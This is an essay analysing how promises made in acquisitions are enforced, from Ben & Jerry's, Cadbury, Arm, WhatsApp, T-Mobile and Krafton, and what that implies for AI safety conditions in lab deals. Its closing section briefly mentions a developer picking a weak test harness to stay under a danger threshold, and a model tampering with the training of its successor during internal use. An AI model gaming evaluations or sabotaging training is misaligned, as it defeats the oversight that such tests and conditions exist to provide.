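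The merger agreement supports Magnum's position on the code of conduct more than its position on the term limit. It requires every director to abide by Unilever's code, so the founders accepted a duty of this kind in 2000, though perhaps not one that covers the contents of a director's phone. It sets no maximum term. The parent company must elect the directors' nominees each year and cannot remove them unless a majority requests it. If the parent can instead declare a director ineligible, the ban on removal gives directors very little protection.

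Magnum also stopped funding the foundation. Ben & Jerry's gave the charity 7.5 percent of its pretax profits before the sale, according to *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review note. The merger agreement guaranteed donations for only ten years, starting at $1.1 million a year. After that, the company could stop if the foundation's work was no longer "reasonably acceptable" to Unilever, or if its trustees disparaged the company. In March 2026 the foundation won permission to join the lawsuit, and Magnum said it remained committed to funding it (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). In July the foundation announced that it would shut down by the end of the year because Magnum had cut its funding. Magnum disputes this account.

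### The ruling of August 2026

On August 21, 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, including those about political statements. He held that the independent directors and the foundation had no right to sue on the company's behalf, and he did not decide whether Unilever had silenced Ben & Jerry's. Castel acknowledged that the board's authority was "in tension with" the limits on its power to sue, but found that the agreement listed all the board's powers and that they "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026)).

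The directors had argued that this reading would make the board's rights illusory, because those rights would depend on Unilever policing itself. The ruling comes close to that result. Castel also granted Magnum's request to drop Ben & Jerry's from the case, so the owner could withdraw its subsidiary from a lawsuit filed in the subsidiary's name.

Castel let the former directors continue to challenge the new eligibility rules. The claims for unpaid settlement money also survived, covering $2.5 million that Unilever allegedly still owes and the yearly payments to Canaan Fair Trade. The surviving claims concern fixed sums and board seats, and the merger agreement expressly lets individual directors sue over the seats. If the former directors win, some may return to the board. Unless a higher court disagrees with Castel, they still could not sue if the parent company blocked another statement.

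The ruling made Magnum the principal defendant in place of Unilever. Magnum welcomed the ruling and said that Ben & Jerry's was "thriving" under its ownership. Cohen told Wells-Spackman that the case was about whether the brand "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with" (*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026).

### How the parent company got around the board

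The agreement treats mission and operations as separate subjects, but most important decisions involve both. For example, the board considers where to sell ice cream a moral question, while Unilever considers it an ordinary commercial one. The agreement has no arbitrator to classify such a decision, and it gives Unilever authority over everything not assigned to the board, so Unilever kept what Hart calls residual control.

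Unilever also kept enough power to get its way without persuading the board about the mission. It could sell the Israeli business over the board's objection, replace the chief executive who cooperated with the board, and set the budget if talks failed. The board could make decisions about the mission, but it relied on staff who reported to the chief executive to carry them out. The board's one strong protection was control over its own membership. Once Magnum had removed the independent directors, it could presumably also give the board's consent to changing the mission clauses.

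Despite this, the board had some influence for the first twenty years. Unilever had bought a brand whose customers liked its politics, so it had a commercial reason to indulge the directors. That protection weakened when a decision cost Unilever more elsewhere in its business than the goodwill of Ben & Jerry's customers was worth.

### Did the board exceed its remit?

Unilever and Magnum argue that it did, because the parent company retains ultimate authority and the mission must remain nonpartisan (BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026)). In an earlier filing, Unilever accused Mittal of focusing "recklessly" on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Magnum says its changes to the board are consistent with the merger agreement and standard in the rest of its business.

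The mission statement attached to the merger agreement gives each side some support. It describes a "progressive, nonpartisan, social mission" focused on children, families and the environment, which helps Unilever defend blocking a post that named a president on the day he took office. But it also commits the company to seek nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice, which easily covers a call for a ceasefire. Under the agreement, the mission's priorities are expected to evolve, and the board has primary responsibility for them. The directors could therefore take up new causes, but that responsibility did not clearly give them power over where Unilever sold ice cream.

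Fried and Reiter go further and argue that the whole design is dangerous, because directors who answer to nobody may harm investors and defeat their own mission. They note that the boycott ended with Unilever giving the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the board wanted. They see the same risk at OpenAI, where all but one of the original directors left after the board fired Altman in 2023. They think this risk explains why Anthropic lets a large majority of its shareholders remove its mission guardians. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

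Their account of the costs to investors should worry anyone who wants a buyer to accept such a board. However, the boycott failed because Unilever could sell the Israeli business without the board's consent. If the agreement had required that consent, the directors would have achieved their aim, and Unilever's investors might have lost more. Founders would therefore want the board's consent to cover asset sales, but a buyer might refuse to accept a board with that much power unless the agreement defined the board's mission much more narrowly.

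## Promises made to public authorities: Cadbury, Arm, WhatsApp and T-Mobile

Ben & Jerry's directors lost most of their case because the right to enforce the agreement belonged to a company that their opponent owned. But a public authority can punish a breach itself, without the buyer's permission, as the attorneys general can with their conditions on OpenAI.

How much a promise to a public authority helps depends on what the authority is allowed to punish. Regulators faulted Kraft and Facebook for statements during their takeovers that were wrong when they made them. The rules those regulators applied did not cover what the companies did afterward. SoftBank and T-Mobile had promised to act in particular ways after closing, so a regulator could hold them to those promises.

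### Kraft and the Somerdale factory

In 2007 the British chocolate maker Cadbury announced that it would close its Somerdale factory in south-west England and move production to Poland, with the loss of about 400 jobs, according to Just Food. In September 2009 Kraft Foods, an American company bidding for Cadbury, said it believed it could keep Somerdale open, and it repeated this in several offer documents. Kraft completed the £11.7 billion takeover in February 2010 and soon decided to close the factory after all.

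The Takeover Panel, which supervises takeovers of British public companies, publicly criticized Kraft on May 26. It accepted that Kraft had "held an honest and genuine belief" that it could save the factory. But the bid was hostile, and Kraft's executives did not get access to Cadbury's managers or learn how far the closure had advanced until the end of January (Baking Business, *Takeover Panel criticizes Kraft Foods*). The takeover rules required bidders to prepare their statements with "the highest standards of care and accuracy" (Corporate Law and Governance, 2010). According to Mondaq's *Kraft makes a meal of Cadbury takeover*, the Panel read this as requiring both an honest belief and a reasonable basis for it, and Kraft had no reasonable basis.

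The Panel therefore punished Kraft for speaking before it knew the facts. Suppose Kraft had inspected the plans first, correctly concluded that it could keep Somerdale open, and then closed it in March to save money. The Panel would have had much less to object to under this rule, because the statement would have been accurate when Kraft made it, but the workers would have been just as badly off.

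Nobody could make Kraft reopen the factory either. A parliamentary committee wanted ministers to monitor Kraft's commitments, and the UK Government agreed but admitted it had "limited powers" to make the company comply or even supply information. The Panel's criticism was a rare measure, its first in almost three years, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Takeover Panel censures Kraft over Cadbury bid* (2010). A columnist in The Independent observed that the deal was done and the rebuke would only embarrass Kraft. Peter Kiernan, a Lazard banker who had advised Kraft, probably lost the most when he withdrew as a candidate to run the Panel.

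### Undertakings and statements of intention

CMS Law-Now's *Takeover promises* (2014) explains that the Panel first responded by holding bidders to their stated intentions for 12 months unless there was a "material change of circumstances". That exception left bidders a good deal of room for excuses. When the American drug company Pfizer tried to buy its British rival AstraZeneca in 2014, people again asked what the Panel could do to a bidder that broke its word. That December, the Takeover Panel's *Post-Offer Undertakings and Intention Statements* (2014) announced rules, effective from January 2015, that divide a bidder's statements about the future into two kinds.

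Suppose an American company bids for a listed British AI laboratory and writes in its offer document that it intends to keep the laboratory's sixty-person safety team. This is a statement of intention, which the bidder must sincerely mean and have reasonable grounds for, the test that Kraft failed. If the bidder changes its mind within 12 months, it has to consult the Takeover Panel and, if necessary, announce what it has done. Under a reform set out in the Panel's *Statements of Intention and Related Matters* (2017), even a bidder that hasn't changed its plans must confirm to the Panel and the market at the end of the period that it did what it said. The Panel asks the bidder for a schedule of all its statements of intention and compares it with press reports, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Takeover Panel update on its expectations* (2024).

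The bidder can still dismiss the safety team in the fifth month if its original intention was genuine and it follows the procedure. It can dismiss the team in the thirteenth month without explaining itself to the Panel, unless it specified a longer period.

The bidder might instead give a post-offer undertaking, a binding commitment. Fieldfisher's *Market reCap November 2014 edition* (2014) summarizes the Panel's proposals, which required a bidder to consult the Panel first, label the promise as an undertaking, and make it specific and precise. The proposals also removed the vague exception for changed circumstances. Growth Business' *Takeover panel consultation on post offer undertakings* adds that a supervisor paid by the company that made the promise could monitor compliance. In the example, "we will support safety research" would be too vague, but "we will employ at least sixty people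 in the safety team until January 2032" could qualify. If the buyer cut the team to forty, the Panel could go to court to enforce the promise.

Bidders don't have to give undertakings, though, and most would rather not be bound. The target's board, its shareholders or the government has to press for one while the bidder still needs their support. The rules also mainly cover public companies. DeepMind was private when Google bought it, so the rules would probably not have helped its founders even if the Panel had adopted them a year earlier.

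### SoftBank's promise to double Arm's British staff

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, was the first bidder to give post-offer undertakings, according to Conventus Law (2016). In July 2016 it agreed to pay £24.4 billion for Arm, a chip designer based in Cambridge (Arm, 2016). Oxford Law Blogs (2016) lists three commitments about Arm, each lasting five years from the takeover: to at least double its UK headcount, to increase its headcount elsewhere, and to keep its headquarters in Cambridge. SoftBank also agreed to have Arm give undertakings on the staff and headquarters, so the promise bound both SoftBank and Arm, which would do the hiring.

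The two companies then published a count of Arm's staff as of September 5, 2016. Arm had 4,401 employees (City A.M.'s *SoftBank confirms creation of 1,700 UK jobs*), 1,749 of them in the UK. SoftBank therefore needed at least 3,498 employees in the UK by the autumn of 2021. City A.M.'s *How SoftBank won “national interest” backing from Theresa May* reports that it also had to keep the share of technical staff at 76.7 percent, which prevented it from reaching the total by hiring an "army of minimum-wage cleaners". At the minimum headcount, this meant about 2,680 technical employees.

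The promise about staff abroad was much weaker. Arm had 2,652 employees outside the UK, and SoftBank had undertaken only to increase that number, so one more employee would have fulfilled the promise.

SoftBank had to report on its progress every year. IT Pro's *ARM hires 1,000 staff after SoftBank buy-out* describes one report, in which SoftBank said it still ran Arm from Cambridge and had opened two new offices there. Some of the employees it counted had transferred from SoftBank, which the rules allowed. Arm was evidently growing, but an interim figure doesn't show whether it had 3,498 British employees when the commitment fell due.

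The Arm case is also a fairly easy test of undertakings, because SoftBank wanted to expand Arm and the promise probably required little that it would not have done anyway. At Somerdale, by contrast, Kraft would have had to keep paying for a factory that Cadbury had already decided it could do without. A case in which a buyer kept an undertaking after it had become expensive would be more informative. SoftBank's promise also ended after five years, after which it no longer prevented SoftBank from moving the headquarters or cutting staff.

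### What could an AI safety promise count?

Headcount is easy to verify because every employer keeps a payroll. The parties knew the starting number, the target and the date, so comparing them took little judgment. Microsoft and OpenAI had no measure that was as easy to check when they tried to define AGI.

Some AI safety measures are about as easy to count. A buyer could promise to employ a certain number of safety researchers, reserve 20 percent of the laboratory's computing power for them, or give outside testers thirty days with every new model before its release. It could also promise a safety board that has five members from outside the company and meets four times a year. If Google had made that last promise in a form enforceable by a regulator, the regulator could have established a breach by 2016, since DeepMind's safety board is known to have met only once.

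These figures measure effort, and a laboratory could meet all of them and still release a dangerous model. A company can also meet a target without doing what the other side hoped for. SoftBank's transferred employees counted toward Arm's total, and an AI company could likewise move engineers into a "safety" department without changing their work. The rule on Arm's technical staff was meant to prevent one such trick. An equivalent rule for AI might define safety research by what the researchers work on, but someone would then have to judge the work, which is harder than checking a payroll.

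Countable terms may be most useful for protecting the people who judge whether a model is safe enough, which can't itself be counted. A regulator can check whether the testers had thirty days and received the final version of the model, and whether the company published their findings before the release.

### What Facebook told the European Commission

Facebook agreed in 2014 to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for about $19 billion. Many people worried that it would combine WhatsApp's data with its own. WhatsApp had promised its users more privacy than Facebook offered. That April, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, warned both companies in a letter that WhatsApp must keep those promises after the takeover, and that breaking them could violate the law against unfair and deceptive practices. The letter restated the companies' existing legal duties and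 added no new condition to the deal.

When the European Commission reviewed the merger for its effect on competition, Facebook said it would have no reliable way to match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts automatically. The company made this claim in the form notifying the Commission of the merger and again in reply to a request for information. The Commission cleared the deal on October 3, 2014.

In August 2016 WhatsApp changed its terms of service and privacy policy to allow linking users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. According to a commentary published by York University, the purpose was advertising and marketing. The Commission investigated and found that it had already been technically possible to match accounts automatically in 2014, and that Facebook's staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million.

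The European Commission fined Facebook for two infringements, the misleading statement in the form and the one in the later reply, and not for merging the data (*Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover*, 2017). The Commission added that the decision was unrelated to any privacy or data protection issues that the new terms might raise. Facebook had described its capabilities to the Commission but had made no promise about its future conduct. If the statement had been true in 2014 and Facebook had invented a way to match the accounts a year later, it could have linked them without committing this offence.

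The fine was equivalent to $122 million, according to Reuters' *EU fines Facebook 110 million euros over WhatsApp deal* (2017). This was about 0.64 percent of the $19 billion that Facebook had agreed to pay. The legal maximum, 1 percent of the company's annual turnover, would have roughly doubled the fine, but the Commission reduced it because Facebook admitted the infringement and cooperated (Agence Europe's *Facebook fined €110 million for providing incorrect information when it acquired WhatsApp*). Even the maximum would have added little more than 1 percent to the cost of the acquisition. A buyer that expected to earn more than that from the combined data could have treated the fine as a business expense.

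However, the largest earlier fine for misleading information in a merger review was only €50,000, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *European Commission Fines Facebook €110 Million for Providing Misleading Information* (2017). The Commission also had a reason not to go further. In 2014 it had concluded that the merger would not harm competition even if Facebook could match the accounts. On that view, Facebook would have received clearance without the false statement. The European Consumer Organisation welcomed the fine but regretted that the Commission had not reconsidered its approval of the merger.

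According to the same analysis, the Commission had not required Facebook to keep the data separate because its task was to protect competition, and it saw no threat to competition even if Facebook combined the data. An authority that reviews an AI merger might likewise have great power over the deal but be unable to ask for a safety condition, because safety is outside the law it applies.

### T-Mobile's national-security agreement

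The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. When it finds a risk, it can negotiate an agreement with the companies and penalize them if they break it.

T-Mobile US signed such an agreement in 2018, before its merger with Sprint, another American telephone company. Deutsche Telekom of Germany owns most of T-Mobile, so the merged company would be under German control. According to CFIUS, T-Mobile violated the agreement between August 2020 and June 2021 by failing to prevent unauthorized access to certain sensitive data. It also failed to report some of the incidents promptly, which delayed the committee's efforts to investigate and limit the harm. In August 2024 officials disclosed a penalty of $60 million, the largest CFIUS had ever imposed (Insurance Journal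 (2024)).

T-Mobile blamed technical problems while combining its systems with Sprint's. It said the data came from a small number of law enforcement requests and never left the law enforcement community. It also said it had reported the matter "in a timely manner", according to Insurance Journal. CFIUS disagreed about the timing and concluded that the violations had harmed national security. Neither side has published the details of the incidents, so outsiders can't judge between the two accounts.

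The penalty was about 0.26 percent of the $23 billion price, proportionally smaller than Facebook's fine. But CFIUS could punish what T-Mobile did after closing, because the agreement covered data handling for as long as it remained in force. CFIUS did not have to show that anyone had lied in 2018. It also punished late reporting as a separate breach, which gives a company a reason to disclose a problem before anyone else finds it.

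### How CFIUS monitors an agreement

According to its own description of its powers, CFIUS may impose such measures only if it can verify compliance and monitor it effectively. The Treasury and at least one other agency with relevant expertise then monitor each agreement.

The most detailed public account of how they do this is in GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S* (2024), from the audit office of the US Congress. The office examined 19 agreements. It warns that they may not be typical, but they show what the government asks for:

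| What the agreement required | Number of agreements, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| The company hires compliance staff who meet set criteria | 17 |
| The government may enter and inspect | 16 |
| The company adopts specific policies or procedures | 11 |
| The company hires an outside auditor or monitor | 8 |

Under one of these agreements, the company had 14 days to nominate a security officer. The agencies interview candidates and can reject them. The officer handles everyday compliance, and some agreements also put a security director on the company's board. CFIUS expects the officer and the director to meet its agencies without anyone else from the company present, and to act in what they reasonably believe is the national security interest. By contrast, Ben & Jerry's chief executive was supposed to carry out the independent board's decisions, but Unilever could dismiss him.

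During a site visit, officials inspect records and computer systems and interview ordinary employees as well as managers. They often bring their own specialists, such as Navy engineers or physicists from the Department of Energy. If an agreement requires an outside auditor, the company pays, but the agencies can review the auditor's qualifications and reject the choice. An AI company could accept all these arrangements without agreeing with the government on a definition of AGI.

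The system still depends heavily on companies' honesty. Colin Costello, a lawyer and former intelligence official on CFIUS, told MLex (2026) that companies report most violations themselves. The government was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions at the end of 2025 and made 40 site visits that year (CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress*). At that rate, an average company could expect a visit about once every six years, although the agencies go more often where they see more risk. They made 79 visits in 2024, an unusually busy year.

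### Penalties, and who can relax the terms

CFIUS has published short descriptions of its other penalties, usually without naming the company. One case from 2024 closely resembles what Magnum did to the board of Ben & Jerry's. A company's majority shareholders organized the removal of all its independent directors, which left it without a security director or a working security committee on its board. CFIUS treated the empty committee as a breach in itself, and the company paid $8.5 million. CFIUS did not have to wait for information to leak or ask whether the directors had standing to sue. The former directors of Ben & Jerry's, by comparison, were still in court more than eight months after Magnum introduced the rules that forced them off the board.

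In another case that year, companies failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary when their deal closed. They agreed to an $18 million penalty, part of which CFIUS could waive, and the foreign buyer agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary. CFIUS can also ask a court for an injunction or, in certain circumstances, reopen its review of a completed deal and impose new conditions. The power to reopen a review is especially useful because it restores some of the leverage a party normally loses at closing.

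The government may not use these powers. The congressional auditors found in 2024 that CFIUS had no documented process for making enforcement decisions as a committee, and officials said this had made it harder to respond to certain violations. For minor first offences, the agencies often just send a letter. The law firm Pillsbury notes that CFIUS disclosed no fines in its report on 2025, but cautions that the committee may have imposed some.

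A company can't get out of its agreement on its own. Most of these agreements have no end date, but the agencies must review them periodically and end or amend them if the threat no longer requires them. The government ended 23 in 2025 and materially changed four. Some were what Costello calls "zombie" agreements, which had outlived their purpose. But political priorities also affect how strictly the government applies the rest. In February 2025 the Trump administration criticized "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" agreements and said that it preferred concrete steps that companies could finish within a set time. Such steps suit a risk that a company can remove once, for example by selling a sensitive division, but they work less well for AI models, because a developer keeps training new ones and reviewing this year's model reveals little about the next.

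## Krafton and Unknown Worlds: a court restores control promised to the sellers

CFIUS can itself punish a company that breaks an agreement, while private sellers have only their contract and the courts. In March 2026 those were enough for the former owners of Unknown Worlds, a Californian video game studio. The studio's buyer, the South Korean publisher Krafton, had broken a promise about its conduct after closing, and a Delaware judge ordered it to give back the control it had taken. The case did not concern safety, but the sellers' contract let named people decide what the company released and when, which is close to what DeepMind's founders wanted from Google.

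### What the sellers obtained

Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire built Unknown Worlds, the studio best known for Subnautica, a survival game set in an alien ocean. They didn't need to sell, and more than 30 companies were interested, so they could insist on favorable terms. According to Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, they wanted to go on making games in their own way, and price was never their overriding concern.

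In October 2021, Krafton paid $500 million for all of Unknown Worlds and promised up to $250 million more in an earn-out based on the studio's revenue. It also agreed that Cleveland, McGuire and Ted Gill, who ran the business side, would keep "operational control". The contract listed what this covered, including the product roadmap, launches, budgets and staff. The three had to run the studio in good faith and in its usual way, and they needed Krafton's consent for certain steps, such as borrowing money or paying dividends. Their control would last through the earn-out period as long as at least one of them still worked at the studio.

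Krafton could dismiss them only for "Cause", which meant a felony, gross misconduct, an intentional and wrongful leak of confidential information, or an intentional act of fraud or dishonesty. The definition did not list disagreements about when to release a game.

### Why Krafton wanted to avoid the earn-out

The earn-out was based on the studio's best four consecutive quarters before the end of 2025, a deadline the sellers could extend by six months. Krafton owed nothing on the first $69.8 million of revenue. Above that, it owed $3.12 for each additional dollar, up to the cap. Dividing Krafton's own forecasts of the payment by 3.12 gives the revenue they imply:

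| Case | Revenue over four quarters | Revenue above the threshold | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | $69.8 million | None | None |
| Example | $100 million | $30.2 million | $94.2 million |
| Krafton's base forecast | About $131.3 million | About $61.5 million | $191.8 million |
| Krafton's best case | About $147.4 million | About $77.6 million | $242.2 million |
| Cap | About $149.9 million or more | About $80.1 million or more | $250 million |

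Between the earn-out's threshold and its cap, Krafton lost at least $2.12 on every extra dollar the studio earned. In the base forecast, it would have paid $191.8 million on $61.5 million of revenue above the threshold. If the studio released its next game after the earn-out period, Krafton could keep the revenue and owe nothing on it.

That game was Subnautica 2, which the studio planned to release in early access in August 2025. In early access, players buy an unfinished game and help improve it with their comments. Krafton estimated the studio's value at about $93.5 million, less than half the projected payment. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, had led the acquisition and thought his company had overpaid. He told Cleveland in May that he would be accountable if the earn-out reduced the studio's book value.

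### The takeover

Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim on June 2 that Krafton would probably still owe the earn-out if it dismissed the three leaders, even for cause. Under the contract, each leader's departure reduced the revenue counted toward the earn-out by only $1 million, which would have saved Krafton about $3.1 million. Krafton could avoid most of the payment only by delaying the game, but the contract let the studio's leaders choose the release date.

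Kim consulted ChatGPT. Its answers suggested that the earn-out would be difficult to cancel, so he used the chatbot to prepare a strategy in case Krafton couldn't negotiate a deal. Krafton followed most of the strategy. It locked the studio out of its publishing account on Steam, the largest online store for its PC games, and posted a message to fans on the studio's website without involving the studio's leaders. On July 1, Krafton dismissed all three leaders and removed them from the studio's board. The new board, made up of Krafton's representatives, barred the studio from releasing the game without board approval. The new chief executive had never played an Unknown Worlds game and worked part-time because he also ran another Krafton studio.

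### Krafton's defense

Krafton had some grounds for complaint. It had bought the studio partly for Cleveland and McGuire, but Cleveland burned out after another of the studio's games failed, and by 2024 he was working about four hours a week, mostly on a possible Subnautica film. McGuire had moved from programming to studying how games affect children with autism. Around the time of the dismissals, the two also downloaded about 172,000 company files, and Will called the downloads wrong.

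However, none of this met the contract's definition of Cause. Will interpreted an "intentional act of dishonesty" as one that aims to deceive. Krafton had known about the founders' reduced roles for months and had encouraged the film work. The leaders had copied the files to protect the studio's work during the takeover, kept them confidential and returned them. Krafton could have asked in 2021 for a term requiring the founders to stay in their old jobs, but the contract had none.

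Krafton also changed its explanation. In its dismissal letters, it gave only one reason, that the three intended to release the game too early. In court, it dropped that reason and relied on their reduced roles and data downloads. Under Delaware law, an employer generally can't rely on a reason it knew about when it dismissed someone but didn't give. It can rely on misconduct it discovers later, but only if it would have dismissed the person for that alone. Vice Chancellor Will didn't believe that Krafton would have fired the leaders of a $500 million acquisition over a data backup.

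Windows Central's *Judge sides with Subnautica 2 founders in lawsuit against publisher Krafton* reports that Krafton continued to say publicly that the game had not been ready, and eventually said it would extend the bonus period to the end of 2026. Inside the company, some executives had thought in 2025 that the game had too little content, but the creative director had favored releasing it that year.

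### What the judge ordered

On March 16, 2026, eight months after the sellers sued, Will reinstated Gill as chief executive with authority over the release and ordered Krafton to restore his access to Steam. She did not reinstate Cleveland and McGuire, because they had left daily operations to Gill and the contract required only one of the three to remain.

As the sole shareholder, Krafton kept the right to choose the studio's directors. But Will declared the board's resolution ineffective where it limited Gill's control, and barred Krafton from using the board "or any other corporate lever" to get around the contract. Ben & Jerry's independent directors had no such order when Magnum changed the rules for their board.

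The court also extended the earn-out period by 258 days, the length of Gill's absence, to September 15, 2026. The sellers could still extend it by another six months. Without the court's extension, the deadline would have passed before Gill returned, and Krafton would have benefited from its own breach. Flanagan, Partin and Jamal (2026) point out in *Del. Ruling Shows Power Of Postclose Governance Provisions* that sellers in an earn-out dispute can therefore obtain more than damages.

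### The settlement

Gill and Krafton kept fighting over the launch after the ruling, according to *Subnautica 2 Devs Are Getting Higher Bonuses Than They Were Contractually Obligated* (Parreno, 2026). The game eventually came out in early access and sold 4 million copies. Krafton had forecast in 2025 that sales of about 1.67 million copies by the end of that year would trigger the earn-out.

The two sides had settled by July 1. Wilson reports in *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit* that Gill stepped down again and that the game's developers will receive much larger bonuses. GamingBolt's *Subnautica 2 Studio CEO Departs Again* puts the payout at more than $250 million, which would exceed the contract's cap, but this figure is unconfirmed. Krafton does not appear to have appealed, and it seems to have settled before Will decided whether it owed damages.

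Gill had been back for three and a half months, and his departure presumably left Krafton in control of the studio. The sellers may well be satisfied, since they had control largely to protect the earn-out. But a settlement like this would end a safety condition if the people who had the right to enforce it preferred money, and the public would have no say.

### Why the sellers could enforce the promise

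The contract made the breach fairly easy to prove. The sellers had to show that Krafton had dismissed the three leaders and taken over their decisions, which Krafton could hardly deny. Krafton then had to prove that it had Cause or some other valid ground. It would be much harder to prove that OpenAI's directors had breached their mission-only duty.

In the contract, the sellers had also appointed Fortis Advisors to act for all of them, including by suing. Krafton owned Unknown Worlds and could have stopped the studio from suing, but it had no power over Fortis. Ben & Jerry's independent directors had no such representative. The sellers also had good reason to pay for a case with 17 depositions and more than 1,500 exhibits, because up to $250 million was at stake.

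Krafton argued that the sellers really wanted money, so damages would be enough. But the contract provided for specific performance, a court order to do what a party promised, and stated that any breach would cause irreparable harm. Will explained that Delaware courts honor such clauses unless the party in breach gives a persuasive reason not to, and Krafton gave none. She also found that losing control over the game's launch was irreparable harm in itself. Ben & Jerry's relied on similar clauses in 2022 and did not win a preliminary injunction, although that was a request for emergency relief before trial.

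Finally, the sellers had unusually good evidence of Krafton's motives. Kim admitted deleting some of his ChatGPT logs, but many internal messages survived. In one, an executive suggested that "it might actually be easier to just do a takeover", and Kim replied, "Set a date." The messages helped the sellers mainly by making Krafton's later explanations hard to believe, since they didn't need to prove a bad motive to show that Krafton had broken the contract.

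### A vaguer promise: the Auris case

In many acquisitions the buyer promises only "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach a goal. Few court decisions interpret such clauses because the parties often settle privately, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. One of the largest disputes to reach judgment was about Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots. Johnson & Johnson bought Auris in 2019 for $3.4 billion and promised up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached certain milestones, mostly approvals from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026) recounts that the robots reached none of them. Fortis sued on behalf of the former Auris shareholders.

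The contract required Johnson & Johnson to treat the robots as it usually treated its own "priority" medical devices of similar commercial potential at a similar stage. The court could therefore judge the company's efforts by comparing its treatment of the robots with its treatment of its other products. In 2024, Will, who also heard the Krafton case, awarded the sellers more than $1 billion.

In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld much of her ruling. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, Justice LeGrow (2026) held that because of the word "priority", Johnson & Johnson could not neglect the milestones whenever profits or competition gave it a reason to. The court also upheld the finding that the company had committed fraud through a false statement by its chief executive.

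But the court reversed Will's decision on the first milestone, which accounted for $300 million of the damages, according to Weinstein, Richter and colleagues in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*. The contract tied that payment to a type of FDA clearance for devices substantially equivalent to existing ones. The FDA decided that the robot's first surgical use did not qualify and needed a more demanding review. Will had held that the implied covenant of good faith, which Delaware law reads into every contract, then required Johnson & Johnson to seek approval through that review. The Supreme Court disagreed because the parties could have foreseen the FDA's change and written a term to cover it.

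A safety condition could fail in the same way. Suppose a buyer promises that a particular government institute will test every new AI model before release, and the government closes the institute two years later. The founders might ask a court to make the buyer use another tester. The buyer could cite Auris and argue that governments often close agencies and that the founders could have named a substitute in the contract.

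Efforts clauses also leave more to argue about. Kamkar's *Delaware Courts Sharpen Focus on Earn-Outs* contrasts the implied duty in the Auris case with the express right to control in Krafton's. The Auris sellers waited almost seven years after closing for the Supreme Court's ruling, while Gill was back at work within nine months of his dismissal. An efforts clause for safety would also need a good standard of comparison, because a buyer that usually rushes its releases could keep doing so if the clause only required it to follow its usual practice.

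### What a safety condition usually lacks

The most obvious difference is that founders typically lose no payment when a buyer skips a safety review, so they have little reason to fund a lawsuit, and a representative like Fortis would have nothing to collect for them. Skipping a review may even protect the founders' earn-out, if it depends on early sales.

Safety conditions are also often too vague to enforce easily, like the "appropriate safety guardrails" in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI. Breaches may be hard to notice, too. Gill could tell when Krafton locked him out of Steam, but an OpenAI director learned of Microsoft's test in India only by chance. A company that skips a review is also less likely to leave messages like Kim's, because it may have acted in haste rather than as part of a plan. Even if such messages exist, the founders probably won't see them unless they can sue and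 demand documents.

A specific-performance clause is easier to copy, but it would often help less. Krafton's breach delayed a game, and Will could make up for much of the delay by adding 258 days to the earn-out period. If a buyer releases a dangerous AI model without the promised review, ordering the review eight months later can't undo the harm the model has already done. To prevent that harm, the founders would have to learn of the plan and get an injunction before the release.

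The Krafton ruling also does not favor the more cautious side. Will wrote that the launch decision belonged to Gill regardless of how finished the game was. If the company had been an AI laboratory and the buyer had wanted more time for testing, the same contract would have let the founders release the model anyway, and the earn-out would have given them a reason to hurry.

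## Contract terms and oversight that could keep a safety condition binding

The Krafton sellers had money at stake and could see the breach clearly. People who negotiate a safety condition usually have neither advantage, so they have to write substitutes into the contract. Lawyers have long had tools for this, and Anthropic and OpenAI began using some newer ones in the autumn of 2026.

### Triggers that an outsider can judge

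Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards for models that reach a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, subject to oversight by the board's Safety and Security Committee. If an investor's contract relied on these capability levels, the investor would depend on executives who have a commercial interest in releasing the model.

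The parties could instead name an outside tester and a score that triggers the condition. Suppose an investor and a laboratory agree that extra safeguards apply to any model that succeeds in at least 20 percent of a fixed set of simulated cyberattacks. They then have to agree on how to run the test rather than on whether a model is "dangerous". OpenAI notes that results depend partly on the "harness", the surrounding software that lets a model use tools, keep track of information and recover from mistakes. The same model might score 15 percent with a poor harness and 25 percent with a good one, so a developer that chose the harness could stay below the trigger without lying. The tester should be free to use the best harness it can find, although this makes the result harder for the developer to predict.

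A fixed test also becomes less useful over time. Two years later, every new model might pass the cyberattack test, while a danger that the original deal didn't anticipate goes untested. The parties can let the tester replace the test each year, provided the new one measures the same kind of danger, or they can apply the condition to every new model regardless of its score. The second option requires more reviews but leads to fewer disputes.

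The contract should also specify whether the safeguards apply when test results are unclear, as Anthropic's often were. If they apply unless the tester can rule out the danger, an unclear result delays the developer, but requiring the tester to prove the danger first leaves the public unprotected.

A safety condition offers more protection if it applies from the first time a company uses a model internally, instead of only before public release. Outside testers have often seen only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise earlier, during internal use. For instance, a model might tamper with the training of its successor. The attack on Hugging Face also came out of internal testing, so a condition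 that only had to be met before release would not have prevented it.

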